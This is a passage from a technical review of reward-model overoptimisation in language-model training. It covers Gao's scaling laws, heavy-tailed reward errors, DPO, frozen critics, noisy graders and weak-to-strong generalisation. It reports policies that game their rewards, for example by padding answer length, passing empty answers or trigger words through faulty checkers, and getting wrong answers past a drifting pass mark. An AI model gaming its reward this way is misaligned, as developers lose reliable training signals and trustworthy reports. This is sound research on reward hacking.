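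The KL penalty slowed the policy and made it settle closer to its starting point, but the gold reward at any given divergence was the same with or without it, so the penalty acted like early stopping. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. The researchers set the penalty to zero in all their other runs, and they caution that its effect may depend on their training settings.

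Divergence is also a poor measure for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning diverged much further than best-of-n for the same gain, since a policy can change in many ways that affect neither the proxy nor the gold reward. A limit of 6 nats, for example, therefore allows less improvement with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

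The second formula also gives a prediction about replacing the reward model. Suppose developers split a run of total distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages and train a new reward model at the start of each. If every new model is as accurate around the current policy as the first was around the original one, and if distances add up across stages, the gold reward is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d) + \beta\, d\log k.$$

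The last term is the benefit of updating. It grows without limit as $k$ rises, so the formula must fail at some point. Gao and colleagues offered the formula as something to test and did not run a multi-stage experiment.

### Why gold reward turns down

Part of the shortfall is ordinary selection for luck. Let the proxy score be $\hat X = X + Z$, where $X$ is quality and $Z$ is independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among outputs with proxy score $\hat x$, the average quality is

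$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \hat x\;\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

If quality and noise have equal variance, outputs that score 4 have an average quality of 2, and the other 2 points are error. Noise of this kind makes the gold score rise more slowly under optimisation but can't make it fall, as in Reddy and Karmakar's calculation for best-of-n.

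A downturn requires errors that get worse as the policy moves. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model learns to reward length, and nothing in its data shows when longer answers stop being better. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in the data, where the learned rule is wrong. They attribute most of the $\beta$ term to failures like this on outputs unlike the training data, and they attribute the flattening to noise. This is an interpretation of the fitted curves, since they ran no experiment to separate the two causes.

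One of Gao and colleagues' examples shows how erratic the process is for a single prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The smallest samples produced rambling about mussels and pipes, and the best of 10 was a sponge, which is the right answer. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, which the proxy scored almost four times as high as the sponge and the gold model scored below average. Of 30,000 outputs, the proxy scored a definition of a pothole highest. The gold model scored the pothole slightly higher than the sponge, so it was wrong on this riddle too. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out the gap between the labels and what people want. The proxy and gold model also share an architecture, so they may well share some faults.

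### Errors with heavy tails

In Gao's experiments the KL penalty didn't improve the trade-off, but it might still prevent a disaster. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that whether it does depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors. Errors are light-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls at least exponentially, as with people's heights, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly, as with wealth.

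Kwa and colleagues proved that when a reward model's error is heavy-tailed, some policies can get arbitrarily high reward while diverging little from the base model and being no more useful than it. Suppose that one output in 100 million scores above 10,000 by mistake, and that such outputs are of average quality. A policy that picks one of these outputs 1% of the time, and otherwise writes as before, raises its average reward by at least 100 with a divergence of only about 0.13 nats. If the tail is heavy, there may also be one output in a trillion that mistakenly scores above a million. Picking those just 0.1% of the time raises the average reward by at least 1,000 with a divergence of about 0.02 nats. The second policy gains ten times as much reward with less divergence, though its outputs are no better on average than the base model's.

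With an exponential tail, a score above 10,000 would have a probability of about $e^{-10{,}000}$. Raising that probability to 1% would add about 100 nats to the KL divergence, so the penalty would grow about as fast as the reward. Kwa and colleagues showed that when the error is light-tailed, the optimal policies become arbitrarily good as the penalty weakens.

This seems hard to reconcile with the downturn that Gao and colleagues measured, especially since Kwa and colleagues also tested existing reward models and found their errors consistent with light tails. But light tails can't be enough. If a reward model's error were always minus two times the quality of the output, its score would be the quality with the sign reversed, and training would make the policy worse however thin the tails were. A guarantee of this sort also needs errors that depend little on quality, and the length example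 shows how optimisation can lead to outputs where errors do depend on it. Kwa and colleagues also point out that their finding may not hold for later reward models, because heavy-tailed distributions are common in practice. A grader that gives only 0 or 1 avoids heavy-tailed errors, since its errors can't exceed 1.

### The same pattern without a separate reward model

Some training methods skip the reward model. They begin from the formula for the optimal policy, $\pi^* \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, and solve it for the reward, where $\beta$ is again the strength of the KL penalty and not Gao's coefficient. The reward is then $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when one compares two outputs. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the best-known of these methods, puts this expression into the preference loss and trains the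 policy on the comparisons directly:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right).$$

The policy acts as its own reward model, and only the set of comparisons is frozen. One might expect this to prevent overoptimisation, since no separate network scores unfamiliar outputs during training.

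*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) also found overoptimisation in DPO and two of its variants, IPO and SLiC, which replace the logarithmic loss with other functions. The researchers trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and tried seven strengths of the penalty on divergence from the starting model for each method. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For all three methods, the models' win rate rose with divergence and then fell. Models with a weak penalty often did best a quarter of the way through their single pass over the data, then got worse.

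Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a curve quadratic in the KL divergence. A curve quadratic in $d$, the shape Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The hump is therefore well established, but these data don't determine its exact form.

Model size had a clearer effect here than in Gao's comparison of policies. The 1-billion-parameter model reached high divergence and declined almost at once, while the largest model declined less, and little or not at all with IPO. The two results are probably compatible, because in direct alignment the policy is also the reward model, so enlarging it should bring the benefit that Gao and colleagues saw from a larger proxy reward model.

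DPO's most obvious fault is that it tends to make answers longer, because annotators often prefer long ones. Rafailov and colleagues tried to fix this by adding a length correction to the training objective. The correction changed the win rate at each level of divergence but didn't remove the hump, and may have made it worse. At low divergence, the corrected model did worse than the ordinary one. Length is evidently not the only feature that training can exploit. Rafailov and colleagues also found that weaker models, and models kept close to their starting point, relied on length more. They hypothesise that a model with little spare capacity learns the simplest pattern in the preferences first.

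Among models of the same size, those that predicted the human preferences more accurately didn't write better summaries. Accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons is a common way to choose between reward models, but it didn't indicate which run had been optimised too far.

### How much divergence the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons without finding a clean law for it. A theory from September 2026 supplies one. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model the possible responses as a large collection whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of them suitable. A policy sees the results of $M$ comparisons and may move up to $K$ nats from a starting policy that knows nothing about rewards. Whatever method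 it uses, its average gain $\Delta$ satisfies

$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The bound combines two limits. The first comes from a standard inequality in information theory, which gives $\Delta \le K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$. Choosing $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$ minimises the right-hand side and gives $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$, which is the initial growth in proportion to $d$ that Gao and colleagues observed. The second comes from counting the responses in the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, and the policy has no information about any others. So it can at most pick the best of the $2pM$ or so suitable responses, and the highest of $m$ normal draws averages at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$. The researchers also construct a dataset and a proxy whose gain comes within a constant factor of the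 bound.

The useful divergence therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling them supports another 0.7 nats. If every response suits the prompt, increasing the comparisons a hundredfold, from 3,000 to 300,000, raises the upper bound on the gain by 24%, from 4.2 standard deviations to 5.2.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the value of n, up to 8,192, at which best-of-n sampling gave the highest gold reward. For the smallest proxy, the predicted law, $\sqrt{\log M}$, accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$, 80% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57% for a straight line. The experiment therefore hardly distinguishes $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$ for that proxy, but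 the difference was statistically significant for the larger proxies with noiseless labels. The predicted law also held approximately when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

The theory explains why further optimisation stops helping, but not why it starts to do harm. The proxy in the researchers' construction is the exact expected reward given the comparisons, so its errors are never systematic and optimising it further does no harm. Their warning that a larger $K$ risks overoptimisation comes from earlier experiments, not the theorem. They also did not train a policy. The second optimisation method they tested reweights the same 8,192 responses to approximate the result of reinforcement learning, so it misses anything a policy might learn to write that the starting model almost never writes. They enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so some of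 the improvement may come from a wider range of subjects.

### A frozen critic that kept its ranking

In some runs, however, a frozen reward has lasted. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used PPO's critic as the reward. Developers usually discard this second network, which learns during training to predict from a partial answer whether the finished answer will be correct. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for 800 steps, with an answer checker supplying the reward. They then froze the critic and resumed training the policy from its state at step 700, with the critic's output as the only reward. The method, which they call Reward-Free Policy Optimization, needs no new labels, but the critic had already learned from 563,200 checked answers.

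The critic scored a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one about 96% of the time (a measure known as AUC). But among answers to the same problem with the same outcome, it gave longer ones lower raw scores. In an early run that used the raw score as the reward, the policy shortened its answers by 73% within 100 steps, effectively ceasing to reason, and its accuracy on held-out problems fell by 17 percentage points.

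Li and colleagues therefore subtracted an estimate of the length bias from the reward and replaced the score with 1 if it passed a threshold and 0 if it didn't. They set both corrections once, using 512 answers from the starting policy. Other runs kept the continuous score and subtracted the length bias to different degrees. From a starting point of 21.2%, the runs solved the following percentages of AIME 2026 competition problems.

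| Reward from the frozen critic | Change in answer length | Peak | End of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous, no length correction | −35% | 23.8 | 17.1 |
| Continuous, weak correction | −4% | 24.2 | 22.1 |
| Continuous, medium correction | +13% | 25.4 | 19.6 |
| Continuous, full correction | +34% | 29.2 | 16.2 |
| Pass or fail, average of three runs | within 13% | 25.7 | 21.2 |

Every continuous run rose and then fell, and three of the four ended below the starting point. The run with the highest peak also had the largest fall. It peaked at 29.2, above the 25.0 that PPO reached with a real answer checker, so the critic's scores were a useful training signal. By the end of that run, a typical answer stated its conclusion 68 times, up from about twice, and almost no answers finished within the length limit. The critic's average score stayed close to the true share of correct answers throughout,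 so the usual warning sign, a gap between the two, did not appear. The test has only 30 problems and the peaks are single measurements, so small differences in the table mean little.

The pass-or-fail runs went for 310 to 378 steps without collapsing. The critic's AUC showed no significant trend on answers from different stages of training. After 300 steps, one of these policies averaged 41.1% over four test sets, compared with 41.8% for PPO with the answer checker.

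This result offers only limited reassurance. The starting policy already averaged 40.0%, so even the run with true rewards gained only 1.8 points, and the critic was never tested on a much better policy. The trend test was also fairly weak. In one of its two runs, the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a fall in AUC of about 0.06. The test also pooled answers to different problems, and much of the critic's skill lay in recognising which problems were hard. A reward has to rank attempts at the same problem, and on that task the critic's AUC was about 0.84 before this stage of training began.

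The ranking held, but the pass mark drifted as the policy slowly learned to get more wrong answers past it. At first the critic's pass rate exceeded the share of correct answers by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, and by step 300 the excess was about 5 points. Over the same period, the share of correct answers on the training problems rose by only one or two points. In a run where the answer checker graded a random half of the answers, the excess was only 1.3 points at the end.

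### Frozen reward models in simulated tasks

A frozen reward model also did well in experiments that didn't involve language. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, studied seven small tasks, four on a grid and three with simulated robots, in which the reward signal contains a loophole. In one, the agent should push a box upward, but a cell at the bottom gives a spurious bonus of 5 points each time the agent steps on it. Their method screens each new experience and discards it if learning from it would lead to behaviour that the agent's current reward model scores worse. To see how much the screening contributes, they also ran a version without it, in which they fitted a reward model to data with no hacking in it, froze it, and trained the agent on the model's predictions instead of the observed reward.

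On the true objective, this simpler version matched an agent trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. Continued policy training helped, at least in the robot tasks, where a policy frozen after the initial data did substantially worse. The frozen reward model's training data didn't include the loophole, so the model didn't reward exploiting it, whereas a model that kept learning from the observed reward would have learned to value the bonus. Freezing the reward model helped in this unusual case because the source of new labels was corrupt. That reason doesn't apply when new labels come from careful annotators.

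The two failures came from situations that the early data didn't cover. In one task, the agent should always avoid a certain cell but loses points for crossing it only when a supervisor is present. The supervisor was always present in the reward model's training data but was absent half the time afterwards. The frozen model's predictions were poor in the new situation, and nine of ten runs did worse than the worst run with the true reward. In the other task, the agent waters tomatoes, and a bucket on the grid makes every tomato look watered. A reward model based only on appearances can't distinguish tomatoes that are watered from those that only look watered, and the agent's apparent reward rose while the real watering declined.

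On a task with a four-legged robot, the frozen model succeeded on average but failed in one of ten runs. In that run, the policy exploited errors in the model, and its predicted reward rose far above anything achievable while its true performance collapsed. The failure barely changed the average over the ten runs. Opryshko and colleagues conclude that a frozen model is enough when the early data already capture the true reward, and they expect this to be less common when a small dataset has to represent a complicated task.

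### What separates the runs that held

Much of the difference comes from coverage, meaning how well an evaluator's training data represent what it later grades. Li and colleagues trained their critic on outputs from a policy almost identical to the one it later graded, including outputs from 100 steps past the point where that policy restarted. When they capped answers at 1,024 tokens, only 0.7% of answers finished, and the critic's training data contained few answers cut off this early. Only 21% of the answers scoring above the usual pass mark were correct, compared with 90% at the normal length, and a policy trained under that cap lost 10 points of accuracy on held-out problems. With a cap of 4,096 tokens, half the answers were still unfinished, but they resembled the critic's training data and training did not break down. In the grid tasks, too, success depended on whether later situations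 resembled the early ones.

The form of the reward mattered as well. Gao's policies and those in the continuous runs of Li and colleagues could always earn more by raising the score. Under a pass mark, an answer that already passes earns nothing extra for being longer, shorter or more emphatic, so the policy has no incentive to push it into unfamiliar forms. The policy can still gain by getting wrong answers to pass, which is where the drift appeared. The continuous reward did reach a higher peak for a while.

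The amount of optimisation is harder to compare because Li and colleagues count training steps, while Gao and colleagues measure divergence. Li and colleagues deliberately kept each step small, with one update per batch, so 300 steps may produce less divergence than Gao and colleagues' policies had reached at the peak. Other policies trained with a fixed grader have deteriorated late in training, including one in *Cooper* (2025) that collapsed under a static reward model and some that declined under test-based rewards. But training length can't be the whole explanation. With the same critic and starting policy, accuracy fell below its starting level within 87 steps under the continuous reward without a length correction, whereas it was still holding up after 300 steps under the pass-or-fail reward.

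## Whether the grader's quality caps the model's

A grader can stay accurate for a whole run and still limit what the policy learns. It may give every output the same score, or its scores may track quality so loosely that choosing the highest-scoring outputs gains little. It may also repeat the mistakes of the people or models that labelled its training data. Researchers describe each of these as a ceiling, but not all of them stop a policy from improving.

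### When every output gets the same score

Suppose a policy writes eight programs for one prompt and all eight pass the tests. Every reward equals the group's mean, so all eight advantages are 0 and the policy learns nothing from this prompt, even if one program crashes on an input the tests leave out. If one program had failed the tests, its advantage would have been −2.65 and the other seven would each have had an advantage of 0.38.

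If each output passes independently with probability $p$, all eight outputs in a group get the same score with probability $p^8 + (1-p)^8$. This is below 1% when $p$ is 0.5, but 43% when $p$ is 0.9 and 92% when $p$ is 0.99. A fixed set of prompts and tests therefore loses its signal as the policy improves. The same happens on prompts that are far too hard, since a policy that succeeds 1% of the time also produces uniform groups 92% of the time. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, notes that uniform groups are common even when the checker is correct. The training method DAPO filters them out, which saves computation but adds no information.

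If the tests cover everything the user wanted, eight passes mean that the policy has learned the task. Saturation limits further improvement when outputs that pass still differ in ways that matter, and engineers then need harder prompts, more tests or new criteria.

A rubric distinguishes between answers more finely than a pass mark does, but adding up its points can hide the differences. An accurate but incomplete answer may get the same total as a complete but inaccurate one. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) measured this with a 4-billion-parameter policy and a 32-billion-parameter judge. Among answers to the same prompt, the variance of the total score averaged 0.10, compared with 0.17 for the accuracy criteria alone and 0.20 for the instruction-following criteria.

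### What a mediocre grader costs

In the best-of-n formula from Reddy and Karmakar, which assumes normally distributed scores, a grader with correlation $\rho$ gains $\rho$ times what a perfect grader would. Their proof shows why the formula never predicts a downturn. They split the gold score of each output into two parts:

$$G_i = \rho P_i + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z_i.$$

Here $P_i$ is the proxy score and $Z_i$ is the part of quality that the grader can't detect, which is independent of every proxy score. Choosing the output with the highest $P$ therefore doesn't favor high or low $Z$, so the chosen output's $Z$ averages zero however many outputs the grader chooses from. Its average quality is $\rho$ times the average highest proxy score.

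With $\rho = 0.5$ and 4,096 samples, the highest proxy score averages 3.63 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen output is 1.81 standard deviations better than average. A perfect grader achieves about the same gain with 18 samples (1.82). Reddy and Karmakar also give a shortcut, by which a grader with correlation $\rho$ needs $N^{1/\rho^2}$ samples to match a perfect grader with $N$. Here the shortcut gives 8 samples for the perfect grader instead of 18, because $8^4 = 4{,}096$. It is only accurate when the number of samples is extremely large, and in their simulations it overstated the samples needed by up to 24 times.

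In this model, improvement takes more samples with a poor grader but doesn't stop. The highest of $N$ normal draws keeps growing, roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, so selecting with any positively correlated grader could reach any level of quality given enough samples. Reddy and Karmakar write that a model can't improve beyond its judge's ability to discriminate, but their own formula contradicts this for best-of-n. Their claim holds only if the grader makes kinds of errors that the formula leaves out, such as heavy-tailed errors or errors that grow with the score.

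Their experiments show that real graders can do much worse or much better than the formula predicts. In a search over short programs, using a grader with a correlation of about 0.5 yielded only 32% of the gold reward available at 4,096 samples, and gold reward had stopped rising at about 256. With a grader whose correlation was 0.77, gold reward was still rising at 4,096. Language-model judges of Python code had a correlation of only 0.12 with the test results, yet the programs they chose from 32 candidates earned 74% of the available reward.

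The formula does badly on the judges partly because linear correlation depends on how the scores are spaced, whereas best-of-n uses only their order. A judge that gives nearly everything 9 or 10 may correlate weakly with quality and still rank a good program first. When Reddy and Karmakar used a rank-based measure, their median prediction error for these judges fell from 79 percentage points to 4. The measure was less accurate for the program search, where the grader's errors followed patterns in the code.

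### How a policy can overtake its grader

If annotators are wrong a fifth of the time, it may seem that a policy trained on their verdicts can be right at most four-fifths of the time. This is false if their mistakes are random. Let $f$ be the probability that the grader passes a wrong answer and $m$ the probability that it fails a correct one. A correct answer then earns $1-m$ on average and a wrong one earns $f$, so a policy that is right with probability $c$ earns

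$$\mathbb{E}[r] = f + (1-f-m)\,c.$$

If $f+m$ is below 1, this rises with $c$, so the best policy is the one that is always right, as it would be under a perfect grader.

Suppose the grader passes 30% of wrong answers ($f = 0.3$) and fails 20% of correct ones ($m = 0.2$), and the policy starts at 60% correct. Then 48% of its outputs are correct and pass, and 12% are wrong and pass, so 80% of those that pass are correct. Sampling more outputs and picking one that passed can't raise accuracy above 80%. But if engineers train the policy to write like the outputs that passed and then grade its new outputs afresh, each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $(1-m)/f$, or about 2.7. Accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, then 91%, then 97%, even though the grader's error rates stay the same.

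Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a similar result for GRPO. If $p$ is the probability of a wrong answer, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ the standard deviation of the rewards, then in their simplified model

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{1-f-m}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

Wrong answers die out if $1-f-m$ is positive and take over if it is negative; if it is zero, the policy drifts. Rad and colleagues conclude that noise affects the "rate, not fate" of learning, but the effect on the rate can be large. With a perfect checker, the share of wrong answers, $p$, eventually falls as $1/t^2$, so reaching 0.1% takes about three times as long as reaching 1%. If the checker sometimes fails correct answers, $p$ falls only as $1/t$, and the same reduction takes about ten times as long. With a perfect checker, a rare wrong answer is the only one that fails, so the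 standard deviation of the rewards is small, and dividing by it magnifies the correction. Random failures among the correct answers keep the standard deviation from shrinking, which removes this advantage.

In the equation, a $p$ of exactly 1 also stays at 1 regardless of the grader, because the policy never writes a correct answer for training to reinforce.

Experiments with artificial noise mostly support the theory. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that the average unit-test reward peaked at 0.892 when both error rates were 5%, at 0.869 when both were 30%, and at 0.781 when both were 50%, where passing carries no information about correctness. These results each come from a single seed, and taking the best of many evaluations inflates the score of an erratic run. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, Lv reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions,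 and a Qwen model improved from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% under clean rewards. A Llama model collapsed with only 30% reversed, where the theory predicts slower learning, so tolerance for noise also depends on the policy.

A frozen checker, however, usually gives the same output the same verdict every time, so its errors follow a pattern, even if nobody knows what the pattern is. The average $f$ can then mislead, because the checker accepts each kind of wrong answer $k$ at its own rate $f_k$. Correct answers, which it accepts at rate $1-m$, remain the most rewarding only if $f_k < 1-m$ for every kind of wrong answer that the policy can produce.

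Suppose a checker fails 10% of correct answers and passes only 2% of wrong ones, but that 2% consists of empty answers, which it always passes. The overall figure, $1-f-m = 0.88$, looks excellent. But an empty answer earns 1 and a correct one earns 0.9 on average, so the best-scoring policy writes nothing. Egashira's experiments, which Gupta and Joshi also review, introduced errors like this in arithmetic tasks. When "python" triggered a false pass, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The policy didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, which fits the inequality, since a correct answer earned more on average than the trigger did.

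Errors can also depend on the question. If an answer key is wrong for 5% of questions, the highest-scoring policy gives the key's wrong answers to those questions and can be right on at most 95%. Random grading errors slow learning, but a policy learns to repeat consistent mistakes in the key.

Graders' error rates vary widely. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), public tests for code caught 82–91% of wrong answers, constraint checks on logic puzzles caught 35–56%, and a language model checking olympiad answers caught only 9–13%. For the language model, $f$ is therefore at least 0.87 and $1-f-m$ at most 0.13. Even if all its errors were random, it would provide at most about an eighth of a perfect grader's signal. Plesner's experiments, also in Gupta and Joshi's survey, give fairly direct evidence of a ceiling. The policy's reward levelled off at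 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter grader but reached 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter grader.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time. Fitting a reward model to many labels similarly averages out independent errors, so the model can be more reliable than any one annotator. Averaging doesn't correct mistakes that most annotators share, such as mistaking a confident tone for knowledge.

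In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied whether a model can outperform a weaker model that supervises it, which they called weak-to-strong generalisation. They trained a large language model on labels produced by a smaller one, as a stand-in for humans supervising models more capable than themselves. The larger model usually outperformed its teacher but fell short of a copy trained on correct labels. One explanation is that the larger model already learned most of what it needed in earlier training, so the labels mainly show it which task to do. If so, stopping after a few passes over the data may keep it from also learning the teacher's mistakes.

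*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analyzed this brief training mathematically, in a regression setting, and found that the student needn't converge on the truth even with unlimited data. The student's prediction is a mixture of what it learned earlier and the weak labels, and both can be biased. Suppose the true value is 10 and the teacher's label is 9. If the student would have predicted 8 from its earlier training, no mixture of 8 and 9 gives 10. But the student can still beat its teacher. If it would have predicted 12, an even mixture gives 10.5, which is closer to the truth than the teacher's label.

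*Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) repeats a warning from Burns and colleagues that a strong model may learn to imitate its teacher's errors if they are easy to learn. It adds that a misaligned teacher could pass on its misalignment, though the researchers had no suitable data to test this. In both cases, the student picks up the errors that follow a simple pattern. Burns's experiments are a milder test than reinforcement learning, because a student that copies a fixed set of labels cannot search for new outputs that its teacher would misjudge.

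### Why a more accurate reward model can train a worse policy

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small T5 language models to answer factual questions at length, using reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness that they had trained for different numbers of steps. On all three measures, the best policies came from reward models of moderate accuracy. If reward models set a ceiling, more accurate ones should have produced better policies.

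Chen and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, but they had little means of showing it. They scored the policies with other reward models, which were only 70%, 78% and 71% accurate on the three tasks. The most accurate reward models used in training reached 69%, 77% and 70%, so the evaluators were better by only about one percentage point on each task. A policy that scored lower may therefore have disagreed with the evaluators without being worse.

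Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer a better-supported explanation. Accuracy measures whether a reward model puts outputs in the right order and ignores how far apart it scores them. They call the spread of scores among the outputs that a policy is likely to write for a prompt the reward variance:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big].$$

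If the variance is low, nearly every output the policy samples gets about the same score, and the gradient is close to zero. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance a thousandfold therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. Saturation is the extreme case, where the variance is zero.

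To test the theory, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with several reward models, using a separate reward model as the ground truth. They rescaled the scores to make their variances comparable.

| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on the dataset's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Reward model trained on the dataset's outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
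| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth with compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed ground truth ranked every pair correctly but had low variance, and it improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. During the first couple of epochs (passes over the prompts), training on one imperfect reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the ground truth itself. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's outputs. Including the compressed ground truth in the experiment partly explains the negative correlation. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

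Accuracy still matters in long runs, where the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell with the imperfect reward models. It also matters in best-of-n, where a perfectly accurate grader is always the best choice and the spread of its scores doesn't matter. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes three reward models that did about equally well in best-of-n, but two of them quickly degraded the policy under PPO.

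Some of the benefit of high reward variance may just be faster training. Razin and colleagues mainly used RLOO, an algorithm that compares each output's reward with the rewards of other outputs for the same prompt but doesn't divide by their standard deviation. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) points out that under RLOO, a reward model with more widely spread rewards acts like a higher learning rate, which engineers could set directly. GRPO does divide by the standard deviation, which should remove much of the difference, although Razin and colleagues say their conclusions also hold for GRPO.

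Variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Razin and colleagues prove that one reward model can be better than another for training some starting policies and worse for training others with the same initial quality. If a reward model scores one excellent answer highly and all others equally low, a policy that never writes that answer learns nothing from the scores. By the same reasoning, a frozen reward model might separate a policy's early outputs well but barely separate its later ones.

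### Helpful errors and misleading benchmarks

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a study by some of the same researchers, shows that a wrong score can even help. In its simulations, the best output is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and bad ones −1. Suppose the policy initially writes the best output 1% of the time, the mediocre one 20% and bad ones 79%, so its average reward is −0.62. In the study's simplest model, an output's logit, which determines its probability, grows at a rate equal to that probability times the amount by which the output's reward exceeds the average. That rate is 0.016 for the best output and 0.284 for the mediocre one, so the policy soon writes almost nothing but the mediocre output and can keep doing so for a very long time. If a faulty reward model scores the mediocre output −1, only the best output is above average and the policy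 shifts directly towards it.

They saw a similar effect when training a language model to follow two formatting instructions at once. When the model got half marks for following one instruction, it sometimes learned only the easier one, but it learned both when it was rewarded only for following both. If the instructions were about equally easy at the start, either reward tended to work. Partial credit is also a common remedy for saturation on hard prompts, and in some of their other runs it worked where the all-or-nothing reward failed.

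Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the language model's gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They also tried an accuracy measure that ignores errors on outputs scoring below the language model's average, since training discourages those outputs anyway. This measure usually predicted the gain better, but still weakly.

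Two graders with nearly equal accuracy can produce very different policies. In an independent comparison, *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy separately with two judges whose accuracies on three benchmarks differed by at most 0.6 percentage points. Rewards rose steadily under both, but one policy kept improving and the other collapsed. The judge behind the collapse more often reached the right verdict for a bad reason, such as preferring a reply to an upset speaker for its bullet points instead of its sympathy, which could teach a policy to write bullet points. On one benchmark, 59% of its correct verdicts had unsound explanations, compared with 40% for the other judge. The comparison covers only one pair of judges, and a judge's written explanation may not be what determined its verdict.

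*RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that reward models that led a standard benchmark did badly when used to train one model on mathematics, code, translation and conversation together. Two of them lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average score from 37.8 to 23.5 and 31.7. With Qwen3-8B, the same two produced small gains, from 29.1 to 29.3 and 33.5. The reward models may not fully explain the Llama model's decline, because rewards that the researchers designed by hand for each task, including exact answer checks and unit tests, also left it below its starting point, at 33.6. Under one of the reward models, the Qwen model's score on school arithmetic fell from 32% to exactly zero, while its score on harder mathematics rose from 20% to 67%. It more likely stopped writing its answers in the form that the arithmetic test expected than lost the ability to do arithmetic.

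## Biases the model picks up from its grader

Many graders give slightly higher scores for features unrelated to quality, such as extra length or a compliment to the user. An engineer who reads a few graded outputs may not notice this bonus, but a frozen grader adds it at every step of training, so a trait that appeared in one output in a hundred can become common.

### How a small bonus becomes a habit

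The optimal policy under the KL penalty, $\pi^* \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, shows how strong the habit can get. To see where the exponential comes from, take a single prompt and write the objective as a sum over outputs:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

Since $r(y)$ equals $\beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the two sums combine into one:

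$$J(\pi) = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

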